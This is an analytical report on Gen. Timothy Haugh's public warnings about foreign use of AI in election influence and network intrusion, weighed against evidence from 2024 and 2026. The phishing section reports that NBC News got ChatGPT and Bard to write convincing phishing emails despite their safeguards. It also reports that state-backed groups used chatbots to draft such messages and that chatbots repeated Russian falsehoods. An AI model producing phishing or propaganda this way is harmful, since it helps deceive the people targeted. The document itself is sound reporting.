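# Gen. Timothy Haugh on foreign adversaries' use of AI in cyber and influence operations

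## Who is Timothy Haugh, and what was he in a position to know?

Timothy Haugh is a retired US Air Force general who led the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command from February 2024 to April 2025. The NSA collects foreign communications intelligence and protects US national security systems. Cyber Command conducts military operations on computer networks. Few American officials see more of what foreign hackers and propagandists do than the head of these two organizations. Haugh warned publicly about how such adversaries could use artificial intelligence before, during and after his time in charge. His warnings get much of their authority from his former posts, but whether they deserve it depends on what he could see and how much of it he could make public.

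Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or code on request, such as a chatbot that drafts a letter to a landlord. An influence operation is an organised, often concealed effort by a state or group to change what a foreign public believes or does. For example, a foreign agency might run a social media page in the name of an invented American parents' group. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published the US intelligence agencies' joint election assessments in 2024. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late-July 2024* (2024) lists the aims of such operations as undermining democratic institutions, stirring up discord and changing public opinion.

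Phishing means sending messages that trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful file or link, such as an email that seems to come from the office IT desk and leads to a copy of the login page. An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer network and what the intruder does once inside. Phishing is a common way to begin an intrusion, but hackers can also get in without it, as they did at the electric and water utility in the small town of Littleton, Massachusetts. According to *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing*, a CBS News report, Chinese hackers got in through a weakness in a firewall, installed no malicious software, stole login details and then posed as an employee. China denies hacking American critical infrastructure.

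### One officer, two organisations

In July 2023, while the Senate was considering his nomination, Haugh described the work of the NSA and Cyber Command in *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Timothy D. Haugh, USAF*. The NSA's two missions are signals intelligence and cybersecurity. Signals intelligence is the interception of foreign communications and other electronic signals. The NSA's cybersecurity mission is to keep intruders out of national security systems, with a focus on weapons systems and the companies that supply the military. Cyber Command runs and defends the Pentagon's networks, supports other military commands, and works abroad to disrupt hackers who threaten the United States. It does not conduct operations inside the country, where the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security take the lead.

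One officer heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, an arrangement known as the "dual hat". Suppose the NSA has secretly gained access to a server that a Russian hacking unit uses. NSA analysts want to keep reading the traffic, but Cyber Command's operators want to disable the server before the unit attacks, which would end the NSA's access. Haugh considered this trade-off perhaps the best argument for the dual hat, because one person, accountable for both results, makes the choice. That person reports to the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence.

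The committee raised the standing objections that the two jobs are too much for one person and that Cyber Command uses up secret accesses the NSA needs for intelligence. Haugh, then a candidate for both jobs, rejected these objections in his written answers. He cited a 2022 study under General Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that found substantial benefits in the arrangement. Lieutenant General William Hartman, who stood in after Haugh, also defended it, telling senators that it let him move with "speed and agility", according to The Record's *New US Cyber Command, NSA chief glides in first public appearance*.

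### What reached his desk

The largest source of intelligence was intercepted communications. Much of this collection depends on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows the NSA to target the communications of foreigners outside the United States. The Record's *NSA, Cyber Command nominee says Section 702 is ‘irreplaceable’* reports that Haugh told the Senate Intelligence Committee that every item in the president's daily brief containing signals intelligence also reflected Section 702 material.

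Haugh also received information from Cyber Command's teams. In *Posture Statement of General Timothy D Haugh* (2024), he reported that they had deployed 22 times to 17 countries to search partners' networks for foreign hackers, and that these "hunt forward" missions led to the public release of more than 90 samples of malicious software. Dozens of companies shared findings with Cyber Command under a voluntary programme, and nearly a thousand worked with an NSA collaboration centre, according to The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA usher in Haugh as new chief* (2024). That centre also houses the NSA's AI Security Center, which works on protecting AI systems from foreign attack and theft.

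The two bodies jointly ran the Election Security Group, which worked to counter foreign threats to US elections. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Haugh's predecessor, General Paul Nakasone, mobilised the group in 2023 for the coming presidential race, partly out of concern about China. According to Haugh, it coordinated intelligence, cybersecurity and operations so that domestic agencies could better defend the vote.

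All this gave him a good view of foreign operators but a poorer one of American victims. Hackers often work through American-owned networks and devices, where Cyber Command does not operate. The FBI told Littleton's utility manager about the breach in November 2023. In the interview that CBS News published after he left office, Haugh said it was unclear how deeply China had reached into American systems. His work on elections was similarly limited. Haugh told senators that "our mission focus is foreign actors overseas", so he could learn what a Russian team posted and what it hoped to achieve, but finding out whether any American voter noticed was not his job.

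It is also hard to tell whether hackers used AI, because a phishing email rarely carries a reliable mark of the software that wrote it. Better evidence would be a conversation in which the hackers discuss their tools, or usage records from the company whose chatbot they used. The NSA is well placed to intercept such a conversation, but the AI company holds the usage records and may not share them.

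### The career behind the warnings

Haugh trained as a signals intelligence officer, and the U.S. Air Force's *General Timothy D. Haugh* lists a degree in Russian studies and a master's in information operations, a military field that includes influence work. During the 2018 midterms he co-led the Russia Small Group, which worked against Russian interference. In 2020 he was Cyber Command's lead in the Election Security Group, and in 2022, as the command's deputy commander, he oversaw its part in defending the midterms. He took charge of Cyber Command and the National Security Agency on 2 February 2024, nine months before the presidential election. His experience with four consecutive federal elections is the best reason to take him seriously on foreign interference.

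His first statements on AI, however, date from July 2023, when he was still the deputy at Cyber Command. He had been nominated to run the NSA but did not yet have a director's knowledge. Senator Martin Heinrich complained at the time that Haugh's written answers to the Intelligence Committee had "largely deferred" to the NSA's leadership, The Record reported, though Heinrich was asking about surveillance rules, not AI.

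The Trump administration dismissed Haugh and his civilian deputy at the NSA, Wendy Noble, on 3 April 2025, and the Pentagon gave no reason, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NSA Director, an Air Force General, Fired with No Cause Stated*. The far-right activist Laura Loomer confirmed to Nakashima, Strobel and Schaffer (2025) of The Washington Post that she had urged the firings in a meeting with President Trump the day before. She also publicly accused Haugh of disloyalty, which he denied in CBS News' *Ousted NSA head Gen. Tim Haugh on his firing*. Anonymous sources in CBS News' *Gen. Timothy Haugh, head of NSA and Cyber Command, is fired* claim that her advice played a part in the decision and that Haugh's perceived closeness to General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs who had fallen out with Trump, counted against him.

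### How far to rely on what he said

Haugh's written answers of 2023 are his most careful statements and in some ways his least revealing. The committee set the questions and supplied much of the premise on AI, suggesting in its preamble that AI might let a modest number of operators work with far greater "scale, speed and impact". Haugh's replies also repeat set phrases. A sentence about rapid technological change requiring "the constant development of new and better approaches" appears, with small changes, in his answers on the most serious cyber threats, on future threats and on adversaries' AI. The answers are good evidence of the position he was willing to put on record, but weak evidence that he had seen any particular foreign unit use any particular tool.

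The verbs in Haugh's testimony in office show how strong each claim is. The posture statement, the yearly written account that a commander gives Congress, reports events, like the 22 deployments, but also contains judgements ("we assess") and forecasts ("we project"). For example, Haugh *assessed* that Russia would most likely attempt malign influence in the 2024 elections. Such a judgement rests on evidence the public cannot see, and it can be wrong. A forecast is a weaker claim still, because it may describe something that no adversary has yet done.

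At a hearing on 10 April 2024, Senator Angus King told Haugh that the United States had no real deterrence strategy in cyberspace. Haugh replied that China and Russia understood American capabilities, but he gave no examples in public and offered to go through them "in the closed session", The Washington Times (2024) reported.

This kind of secrecy limited everything Haugh said as director. In his written answers, he called openness in intelligence "a balancing act" because the agencies must keep their sources and methods from adversaries. If the NSA knew that a Chinese team was using a chatbot because it had read the team's messages, it could lose access to those messages by describing the case publicly. A warning without an example may therefore rest on classified cases or only on a reasonable guess, and an outsider can't tell which. It would be a mistake either to credit Haugh with evidence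 he never showed or to take his silence as proof that there was none.

Conference remarks are looser, and most readers see only what a journalist selected from them. Speakers also tend to use them to ask for something. At a conference in October 2024, Haugh called China "the most daunting of our threats" and pleaded for closer work between government and business, according to The Cipher Brief.

Since leaving office he has spoken more bluntly. In the CBS News 60 Minutes interview, he said America's "overall capacity is getting smaller" while China's grows, which a serving commander would be unlikely to say about his own government on television. But he has not had an inside view since April 2025, so what he has said about AI in 2026 presumably draws more on public reports and his new work than on intelligence.

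### What he stood to gain

A director who asks Congress for money and legal powers has an interest in how serious the threat appears. Haugh (2024), in *Opening Statement of General Timothy D. Haugh*, began by describing a challenge from China "unlike any our Nation and allies have faced before" and, about a page later, called the renewal of Section 702 "absolutely critical". The posture statement of the previous day described threats from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, then praised a new authority that gave Cyber Command control of more than $2 billion in budget. AI was part of the same effort to secure money and powers. Sabin (2026), in the Axios newsletter *Future of Cybersecurity*, reported that 2026 was the first year in which the command had dedicated funding for AI programmes, after years of groundwork in the Pentagon and Congress. Haugh testified in 2023 and 2024, during that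 groundwork.

Haugh had reason to sound reassuring as well as alarmed, because a commander also wants to look effective. On 10 April 2024 he insisted that deterrence was working when the senators thought the defences were failing. His interest in the budget does not make his claims false, but it is a reason to look for support from people who were not asking for the same money.

Since 2025 Haugh has had commercial interests close to the subject of this report. On 29 July 2025 he became strategic adviser to Ballistic Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests only in cybersecurity. Its companies sell, among other things, protection for businesses' use of AI and defences against deepfakes and disinformation, according to Ballistic Ventures' *Former NSA Director and Commander of U.S. Cyber Command* (2025). Insight Partners (2025), a much larger software investor, announced on 11 December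 that he had joined its Government Advisory Board. Insight has more than 55 active cybersecurity companies and has invested over $6 billion in the field since 1995, according to HSToday's *General Timothy Haugh, USAF (Ret.) and Former NSA Director Joins Insight Partners*. The board advises those companies on selling to government, and Insight Partners (2026) quotes Haugh on helping them match their products to "a clear national security need".

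He has also taken academic posts at Yale, for autumn 2025, and later at Georgetown. According to Aspen Security Forum's *Timothy Dean Haugh*, he founded a venture named The Haugh Way and advises "multiple companies", which the profile does not name. Neither Ballistic nor Insight disclosed in its announcement what it pays him or whether he holds shares. Both firms benefit when customers worry about attacks that use AI, and this overlap of interests can be hard for an audience to notice. For example, a photograph in Defense One's *Ex-NSA leaders say Americans are becoming ‘numb’ to cyber threats* (2026) shows Ted Schlein, Ballistic's chairman, questioning Haugh and three other former NSA directors about cyber threats at the RSAC security conference in San Francisco on 24 March 2026.

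### His main statements on AI

- **July 2023:** written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's advance policy questions, the questions a nominee answers before the confirmation hearing.
- **July 2023:** confirmation testimony, including his warning about AI and elections, the subject of TechCentral's *Likely new NSA boss warns of AI dangers* (2023), dated 21 July.
- **10 April 2024:** posture statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee, as commander of Cyber Command.
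- **29 July 2025:** a comment in Ballistic Ventures' announcement of his appointment.
- **April 2026:** remarks at Vanderbilt University's summit on modern conflict and emerging threats, which Sabin reported on 28 April.

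## What did he say about AI and the 2024 elections, and what happened?

Haugh's public warning about AI and American elections amounts to one sentence from his confirmation hearing before the Senate Armed Services Committee on 20 July 2023. He said that in the coming presidential race "the area that we do have to consider that will be slightly different" was the role of generative AI.

This is a mild claim. In the account TechCentral carried, Haugh did not say what AI would do to the election or which country would use it. The article attributes worries about deepfakes to unnamed officials and analysts. When Haugh mentioned China and AI together, he was talking about surveillance and censorship technology that Beijing might export. "Slightly different" is also hard to prove wrong, since almost any use of a new tool would fit the description. It is still possible to check whether foreign governments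 used generative AI on American voters in 2024, and whether it helped them.

### What he said once in office

As director, Haugh said a good deal about foreign influence but very little about AI's part in it. In his posture statement of 10 April 2024, he wrote that Beijing, Moscow and Tehran were increasingly using social media and disinformation sites to "shape narratives and sow confusion". He discussed AI elsewhere in the statement, mainly as a military technology, and did not connect it with the vote or with the Russian meddling he expected. That month he also told a House subcommittee on cyber matters to expect threats to the election from Russia, China and Iran. AFCEA's *U.S. Cyber Command*, the military communications association's account of that hearing, does not mention AI. In his opening statement to another House subcommittee on 11 April, Haugh named only China and did not mention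 elections or AI.

At a Vanderbilt University summit that spring, he called information operations "foundational for every operation" the Pentagon would undertake. According to DefenseScoop's *Information operations will be ‘foundational’ to future DOD efforts, Cybercom chief says*, he talked about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, criminals who threaten to publish stolen files, and what China might tell the American public during a crisis. He also asked whether commanders had prepared their troops for hostile messages "personalized on their own devices". Haugh did not mention AI or the coming election in the quoted remarks, though generative AI is well suited to writing such messages.

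Haugh made the remark that sounds most like a report of real attacks in July 2024. "These are not theoretical discussions," he said at an Intelligence and National Security Alliance event, according to Defense One's *More than 7,000 NSA analysts are using generative AI tools, director says*. He had just been talking about AI in warfare and the need to protect troops and infrastructure from adversaries "who would leverage AI for their advantage". He mentioned elections in passing, alongside tensions in the Pacific and the war in Europe, but did not name an adversary or describe a case.

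Haugh discussed foreign interference with CNN (2026) in his first interview on the subject since his dismissal, but none of his quoted remarks are about AI. He appears never to have said publicly whether generative AI made the 2024 election different in the way he had expected, so testing his warning requires other people's evidence.

### Where AI saves an influence operation work

Suppose a contractor in Moscow wants Americans to tire of paying for Ukraine's defence. The contractor starts with an existing dispute, perhaps over the closure of rural hospitals, because reinforcing a belief is easier than creating one. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, says in NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). A chatbot can summarise local arguments and suggest audiences.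 *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, listed planning and the choice of audiences among the uses of AI that worry him. But AI saves only a modest amount of effort here, because anyone can find a usable dispute by reading American news for an afternoon.

AI saves far more on writing and translating. The contractor once needed people who could write fluent American English, and clumsy phrasing often exposed their work. Now one employee can ask a chatbot for conservative and progressive versions of the hospital story in both English and Spanish, and have all four within minutes.

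The stories then need convincing accounts to spread them. AI can easily supply each account with a name, a face, a biography and some history of ordinary posts. It is less help in keeping those accounts from being removed, because a platform can spot fifteen new accounts sharing the same link within a minute, however natural each profile looks.

The contractor can spread the story through state media, automated accounts or paid influencers. Linvill compares using paid influencers to a shoe company's marketing. Influencers are valuable because they have audiences that took years to build, which a chatbot cannot produce on request. Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, told Drozdiak that AI agents can now run a whole campaign, including distribution. That would reduce the work of posting stories but wouldn't ensure that anyone reads them.

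The operation succeeds only if real people notice the story and pass it on. AI helps indirectly by letting the contractor try a hundred versions instead of five and see which one catches on. But if readers ignore nearly all of them, the extra ninety-five add little. Generative AI therefore cuts costs most at the writing stage, but the operation is limited by how much attention it can get from readers.

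### What the agencies saw in 2024

Forty-five days before the election, ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) reported that Russia and Iran were both using generative AI in their efforts to influence the vote. AI was helping to "improve and accelerate aspects" of their operations, but US intelligence agencies had not seen it "revolutionize" them. "Information operations are the threat and AI is an enabler," one intelligence official said in The Washington Times (2024).

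Russia had produced the most AI content about the election, including text, images, audio and video, although the amount that reached the public varied. Russia aimed to help Donald Trump and damage Kamala Harris. Iranian operators used AI to write social media posts and articles for fake news sites in English and Spanish, aimed at voters on both the left and the right. Pro-China accounts used AI-generated newsreaders and profile pictures to stir up arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion, but ODNI did not find China using AI in any specific operation to change an election result.

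Some of the Russian work needed no generative AI. The agencies judged that Russian operators had staged a video in which a woman falsely claimed that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run, and that they had doctored recordings of Harris's speeches.

ODNI also said the danger depended on whether foreign operators could get around the restrictions built into many AI tools without being detected, develop sophisticated models of their own, and direct the resulting material at the right people. In 2024, they had the most trouble reaching the right people.

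### How far the fakes travelled

A month after the vote, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, reviewed the main operations in *America Resilient in the Face of Aggressive Foreign Malign Influence* (2024). It found that the Russian operation with the largest audience was CopyCop, which other researchers call Storm-1516. John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Russia, ran it. He used commercial tools such as ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 3 to help build more than 160 fake websites, and often filled them with articles that AI had rewritten from real news outlets. But CopyCop's big successes were several videos attacking Harris and her running mate, Tim Walz. The operation often hired actors to pose as whistleblowers or journalists. The AI-written sites hosted the false stories, but the actors seem to have done more to spread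 them.

Operation Overload, also known as Matryoshka, used AI to imitate the voice of the FBI director, Christopher Wray, making false claims about voter fraud. Its social media posts attracted little genuine engagement. Its operators had more success by simply writing to fact-checkers and asking them to look into the operation's own false stories. Fact-checking organisations then repeated those stories more than 250 times.

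A third Russian operation, Doppelganger, copied the design of sites such as Fox News and The Washington Post and promoted the copies through false accounts. It also drew little response from real users. Iran had at least eight fake news sites aimed at American voters, and OpenAI banned several ChatGPT accounts used to write long articles and bilingual comments for the network.

FDD concluded that AI had not made the disinformation more persuasive, but seemed to have helped produce more of it, much of it poor. That fits the contractor's campaign, in which AI lowered the cost of writing but not the cost of attracting attention. FDD also acknowledged that a viral video may not influence its viewers, and that researchers may have missed the best-hidden operations.

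The agencies completed their own review in 2025, but it is still classified. In *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*, Matishak (2026) cites anonymous sources who say the review found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered, although Russia, Iran and China all ran influence campaigns. Officials often reserve "interference" for attacks on voting systems and vote counts. If the review used it that way, its finding does not address whether Russian videos changed anyone's mind.

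Two weeks before the vote, Haugh's predecessor, Paul Nakasone, said that deepfakes and Chinese meddling, both of which had worried him when he left the NSA that February, "really are nonissues to me". He thought broad interference in the presidential race was too risky for Beijing, and he said that adversaries' use of ChatGPT was having no impact, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Nakasone was well informed, but he sat on the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and so had a reason to play down its misuse. His view agrees with what the agencies and FDD said about AI's limited effect, but it is less well supported on China, because Matishak's sources say that Beijing did target particular races. Nakasone himself had noted, however, that Beijing did so in 2022.

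### Did good defences keep the effect small?

Haugh's supporters could answer that the operations failed because the government and others stopped them, and there is some evidence for this. Weeks before the vote, Cyber Command, then under Haugh, secretly attacked at least two Russian companies that were producing propaganda for voters in six swing states, CNN reported. One person briefed on the operation said it slowed the Russians down. The Justice Department had already seized web domains that the trolls used. In the last days of the campaign, ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center helped turn intelligence about Russian AI-generated videos of supposed voter fraud into public warnings. FDD also credits outside researchers, who exposed many operations before they found an audience.

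The same sources give reasons for doubt. The Russian companies kept producing content through Election Day. Doppelganger's operators rebuilt many of their seized sites within 24 hours, so their material was available, but readers still showed little interest. That September, Microsoft's Clint Watts said social media users were surprisingly good at recognising fake content about leaders and candidates, which would limit a deepfake's effect regardless of what Cyber Command did. Defence and dull material probably each explain part of the small effect, but nobody has measured how much. Linzer and Harper (2025) caution in *Countdown to the Midterms* that the absence of a catastrophe in 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability".

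### Better tools and fewer defenders

In August 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt's Institute of National Security, which Nakasone directs, wrote about leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company. The documents appear to describe a system that studies people's social media profiles, creates false personas and adapts their messages to each audience. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reports that GoLaxy allegedly used such personas before Taiwan's 2024 election and to defend Hong Kong's national security law. It had also compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denies the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents.

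Profiling a politician is different from targeting that politician's voters, so the papers, even if genuine, don't show that GoLaxy tried to sway an American election. They are more relevant to ODNI's condition about building sophisticated models. GoLaxy's tools reportedly included a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for anyone to download. An operator with such a model does not need to build one or depend on an American company that can close its account. But DeepSeek released its first reasoning model after Taiwan's January 2024 vote, so the personas in that election cannot have relied on it.

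Nakasone's tone had changed too. He told reporters that month that operators could now create and deliver propaganda "at a scale that we've never seen before". This was a claim about what the tools could do, so it does not strictly contradict his 2024 remark about the effect he had seen.

Meanwhile the Trump administration shut centres dedicated to countering foreign influence at ODNI, the FBI and the State Department, and cut election security teams at the Department of Homeland Security. It accused these programmes of censoring Americans, and ODNI called its own centre "redundant". In the January 2026 CNN interview, Haugh said the government now had fewer ways to punish or expose foreign operations. He said the American public was vulnerable because of its "decreasing ability to discern truth from fiction", and pointed out that the first Trump administration had directed much of the work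 that the second was undoing.

His successor, General Joshua Rudd, later told senators that he did not know whether anyone had set up an Election Security Group for the 2026 midterms, according to another CNN report. The NSA and Cyber Command said that their work against foreign threats continued, and The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to election threats* quotes ODNI as saying that its briefings were "on par" with those of earlier election years. But Matishak reported that in September 2026 officials planned no public warnings before the vote, whereas in 2024 they had sometimes issued more than one a week.

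### The 2026 midterms

The midterms of 3 November 2026 are a poor test of how much the defences had mattered, because the AI tools improved over the same two years in which the defences shrank. Either change could have caused a larger effect.

Foreign operators did use AI. Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in October that a classified report described Russia using AI tools to discredit candidates and the elections themselves, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). The agencies had found no proven Russian attempt to hack election systems or campaign networks. Russia targeted politicians who supported Ukraine. *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the two lawmakers described China's efforts as more targeted,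 and one of Drozdiak's sources said these efforts focused on races that mattered to US-China policy. Iran tried to weaken trust in the electoral system.

Officials also told congressional staff that AI was letting more groups take part, and gave the Lebanese militia Hezbollah as an example. One would expect this, since AI makes writing and translation easier. Hezbollah is a weak example, though, because FDD had already linked an English-language operation to the group in 2024.

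Matryoshka returned with deepfakes of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher telling people not to vote for Democrats. Some clips gained as many as 200,000 views in an hour and then stopped gaining them, with almost no likes or reposts. Bloomberg, which Meduza cites, found that fake engagement had inflated the view counts.

Storm-1516 did better with two videos that made a baseless accusation of misconduct against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. A new account on X with few followers posted them on 20 October, and fifteen accounts that Linvill identified as bots shared the post at once. About twelve hours later, three accounts with large followings picked up one of the videos. One video had roughly 857,000 views within a day, and a single post eventually passed 1.3 million. The research company Graphika said the operators had probably used AI to make the videos,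 and Linvill says that Storm-1516 typically films real actors and swaps their faces. The large accounts, rather than the use of AI, brought the audience. View counts don't measure how many voters were persuaded, and some of these views, too, may have been false.

In October OpenAI reported that Iranian operators had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 stories, which they offered to small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Linvill's view that the copy "looked and felt and read authentic". About a dozen outlets published the operators' work, according to Drozdiak. Most of it concerned the Iran war, and only some dealt with American politics. Still, real newspapers already have readers, which the fake news sites of 2024 had struggled to find.

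Propaganda can also reach the public through chatbots. Jessica Brandt, a former director of ODNI's influence centre, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from the Talarico video. A voter who distrusts an unknown account on X may well believe the same claim from a familiar search tool. In a July 2026 study that Drozdiak describes, the research firm CASM Technology found that chatbots cited a Russian propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries. In his brief 2023 remark, Haugh did not hint at this use of AI, in which the software delivers propaganda as well as helping to write it.

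Most of the public evidence about the midterms dates from before polling day, and it measures views and publications, not votes. Linvill and his Clemson colleague Patrick Warren think persuasion may be the wrong thing to look for. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) talk to them about their study, which traced Storm-1516's invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, from social media to Google searches. A person who looks up such a story may not believe it, but the Russian operators have still chosen what that person is thinking about.

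## What did he say about AI in phishing and network intrusion?

Haugh said more about AI in hacking than about AI in elections, but nearly all of it concerned American hacking. His fullest remarks are in three of the written answers he gave the Senate Armed Services Committee in July 2023. They describe what AI might do for Cyber Command's operators and for the staff who defend its networks. Haugh did not say that the same tools would help a Chinese or Russian team, though they presumably would.

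### Three written answers

Cyber Command grew out of the NSA, whose hackers work slowly and largely by hand to avoid being noticed and losing access. In Question 83, the committee mildly criticized this approach, asking whether the command should work differently, for instance by attacking known flaws with well-known tools, so that AI could help it run more operations, and faster.

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, and exploiting it means using it to do so. For example, an attacker might get a shop's whole customer list by typing certain characters into its website's search box. Haugh replied that AI had "the potential to enhance exploitation of vulnerabilities", to improve the search for new flaws and ways into networks, and to speed up many parts of an operation. He did not address the suggestion about known flaws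 and familiar tools, but pointed to an AI plan that Cyber Command was drawing up with the rest of the Pentagon.

Haugh was more confident in his answer to question 84, on whether AI was better suited to defence. AI "will be a force multiplier for network defenders", he wrote, meaning that the same staff would get more done. He expected it to help them search for intruders, respond to break-ins and install updates that fix flaws. He based this forecast on some experience, as Cyber Command was already using commercial AI to analyse malicious software.

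Only question 85 asked directly about the future threat. The committee wanted his views on AI's effect on cyberattacks, information warfare and military operations in cyberspace, and on when he expected to see it. Haugh wrote that AI "could be a disruptive technology change". Operations that used it might achieve a precision that had previously required skilled people working closely with computers, and do so faster and on a larger scale. He named no country, gave no date and did not mention phishing or information warfare. He ended with what the United States must do to keep its advantage. (In answer 88 he did name China and Russia, but discussed their military uses of AI.)

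The point about finding flaws applies well to adversaries, because a firewall has the same flaws whoever is looking for them. The point about speed applies less well. A Chinese team that wants to stay hidden inside a water utility for years has the same reason to be patient as the NSA, but criminals who want a quick ransom have more to gain from working fast.

### Did he ever describe a real case?

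In July 2023, Haugh answered the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Timothy D. Haugh* (2023). Asked for the main threats relevant to the NSA, he listed China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, terrorists, hackers and drug cartels, but did not mention AI.

Haugh had a better opportunity to discuss this on 11 March 2024, five weeks after he took over, at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing published as *The 2024 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked the panel whether they had seen foreign adversaries intending to use generative AI to deceive American voters. The CIA director, William Burns, cited AI-generated videos by al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, and the Director of National Intelligence, Avril Haines, cited a deepfake of Ukraine's president. Haugh described how the NSA's AI Security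 Center would warn AI companies about threats. The question was about elections, so his answer is little evidence of what he knew about phishing. But when Gillibrand asked him about spying on semiconductor companies, he called China "relentless" in stealing intellectual property and did not mention AI.

At the same hearing, the FBI director, Christopher Wray, said that if China stole American AI to power its hacking programme, "force multiplier" would sound like an understatement. Haugh had used the same phrase about defenders eight months earlier.

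At conferences in 2024 Haugh talked mostly about how his organisations were preparing for AI threats. In June he said the NSA and Cyber Command were devoting more time to the threat of AI-enabled attacks, according to Tucker's *Attacks Against Defense Industrial Base Increasing, NSA Chief Warns* (2024). AFCEA's *U.S. Cyber Command Leans on the Artificial Intelligence Security Center* (2024), an account of the same conference, quotes him as saying the command is "laser focused to counter AI threats". The command had set up an AI task force that April, and one of its three aims was to counter such threats, according to GovCIO Media's *Cybercom Task Force is Working to Mitigate Future AI Threats*. The Department of Defense's *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology* paraphrases him as saying in September that the NSA had a critical role in helping the government understand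 the risk of AI in adversaries' hands. None of these statements amounts to a report of an AI-enabled attack, since a military command may reasonably prepare for attacks it has not yet seen.

At a Senate hearing on 25 March 2025, nine days before his dismissal, Senator Mike Rounds asked Haugh about a plan to counter hostile hackers. Haugh responded with his proposals for building up the Pentagon's cyber forces, beginning with talent management, according to the transcript in CNN's *Top U.S. Intel Officials Testify on War Plans Leak* (2025). That October he told 60 Minutes that American officials were at first surprised that China "would target every American with these capabilities". In the remarks quoted by The Washington Times (2025), he was talking about break-ins at water, power and transport systems, and did not mention AI. His speakers' agency, Harry Walker Agency, now advertises a talk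 on "AI-enhanced threats" in *General Tim Haugh*, but the phrase comes from the agency's sales copy.

Haugh did not say in any of these written answers, exchanges or reported remarks that a foreign state had used AI to write a phishing message or break into a network. He may have said so elsewhere or in private.

### The NSA official who did report it

Rob Joyce, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, spoke about this at a Fordham University conference in January 2024, a few weeks before Haugh arrived. "We already see criminal and nation-state elements utilizing AI," he said, according to NBC News' *NSA official warns of hackers using AI to perfect their English*. Criminals and hackers working for foreign intelligence agencies were using chatbots to sound more like native speakers, which Joyce said helped with both phishing emails and propaganda. He did not name a country or a company, but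 said the users subscribed to all the big-name services.

Clumsy English used to give phishing away, as it did propaganda. For example, a payroll clerk might delete a message that appears to come from the company's bank but begins "Dear esteemed costumer". A chatbot can correct the spelling, match the bank's usual tone and write a French version for a colleague in the Montreal office. The clerk then has to notice something less obvious, such as a slightly wrong address.

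On the day Joyce spoke, NBC News easily got ChatGPT and Google's Bard to write convincing phishing emails, although both chatbots had safeguards against such misuse.

Joyce did not explain how the NSA knew. But in February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft published findings based on the AI service's own records. OpenAI had closed accounts linked to five state-backed groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had used its models for research, translation, coding help and, in some cases, drafting phishing messages. The companies had not found the groups using AI for any significant new kind of attack. Joyce's claim that hackers were using AI therefore has good support, but neither he nor the companies showed how many more people the improved messages had fooled.

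By September 2025 this use of AI was common knowledge. Defense One (2025) said, without citing a source, that AI had made it easier to create convincing phishing emails of the kind used in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

### Where AI helps an intruder

In June 2024, Haugh said that China in particular was "actively" targeting the more than 160,000 companies that supply the US military, Tucker reported. A small company that makes valves for military aircraft, for example, would be a likely target for a foreign intelligence team that wanted its design files.

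The team first researches who works at the company, who its customers are and which of its devices face the internet. A chatbot can summarise public information about the staff in minutes. Daniel McCormack, chief information officer of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, says in AFCEA's *Stealth in the Face of Adversaries* that matching a target to a weak device at the edge of its network once took a lot of human effort, but AI has made this "child's play".

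Next the team must get into the network, by tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw. McCormack says hackers are "absolutely loving AI" for spear phishing, which is phishing aimed at a chosen person, and that criminals also imitate voices and use fake video. Hackers still use flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, but they also make heavy use of flaws that are already public. The article calls these "end days", evidently a mishearing of the trade term "n-days". The Senate committee had suggested much the same approach to Cyber Command in question 83.

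Once inside, the team looks for the design files. Skilled intruders use little malicious software. They take over an administrator's login, read the company's notes about its network and use the tools they find there, much as the hackers did at the utility in Littleton. McCormack said the NSA did not see many hackers using AI at this stage of an intrusion, although it was watching for a change. Patient spies have reason to be cautious about using it, because a program that tries to get into fifty systems in a minute may set off an alarm. The NSA might also miss some cases, since a command issued by software can look the same as one typed by a person.

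Finally, the team copies the files or, in a different kind of operation, damages the systems. AI could help with theft by translating and sorting thousands of stolen documents, so that an engineer reads only the twenty that matter. Sabotage depends more on how a particular pump or control system works, and a general chatbot may have little information about that.

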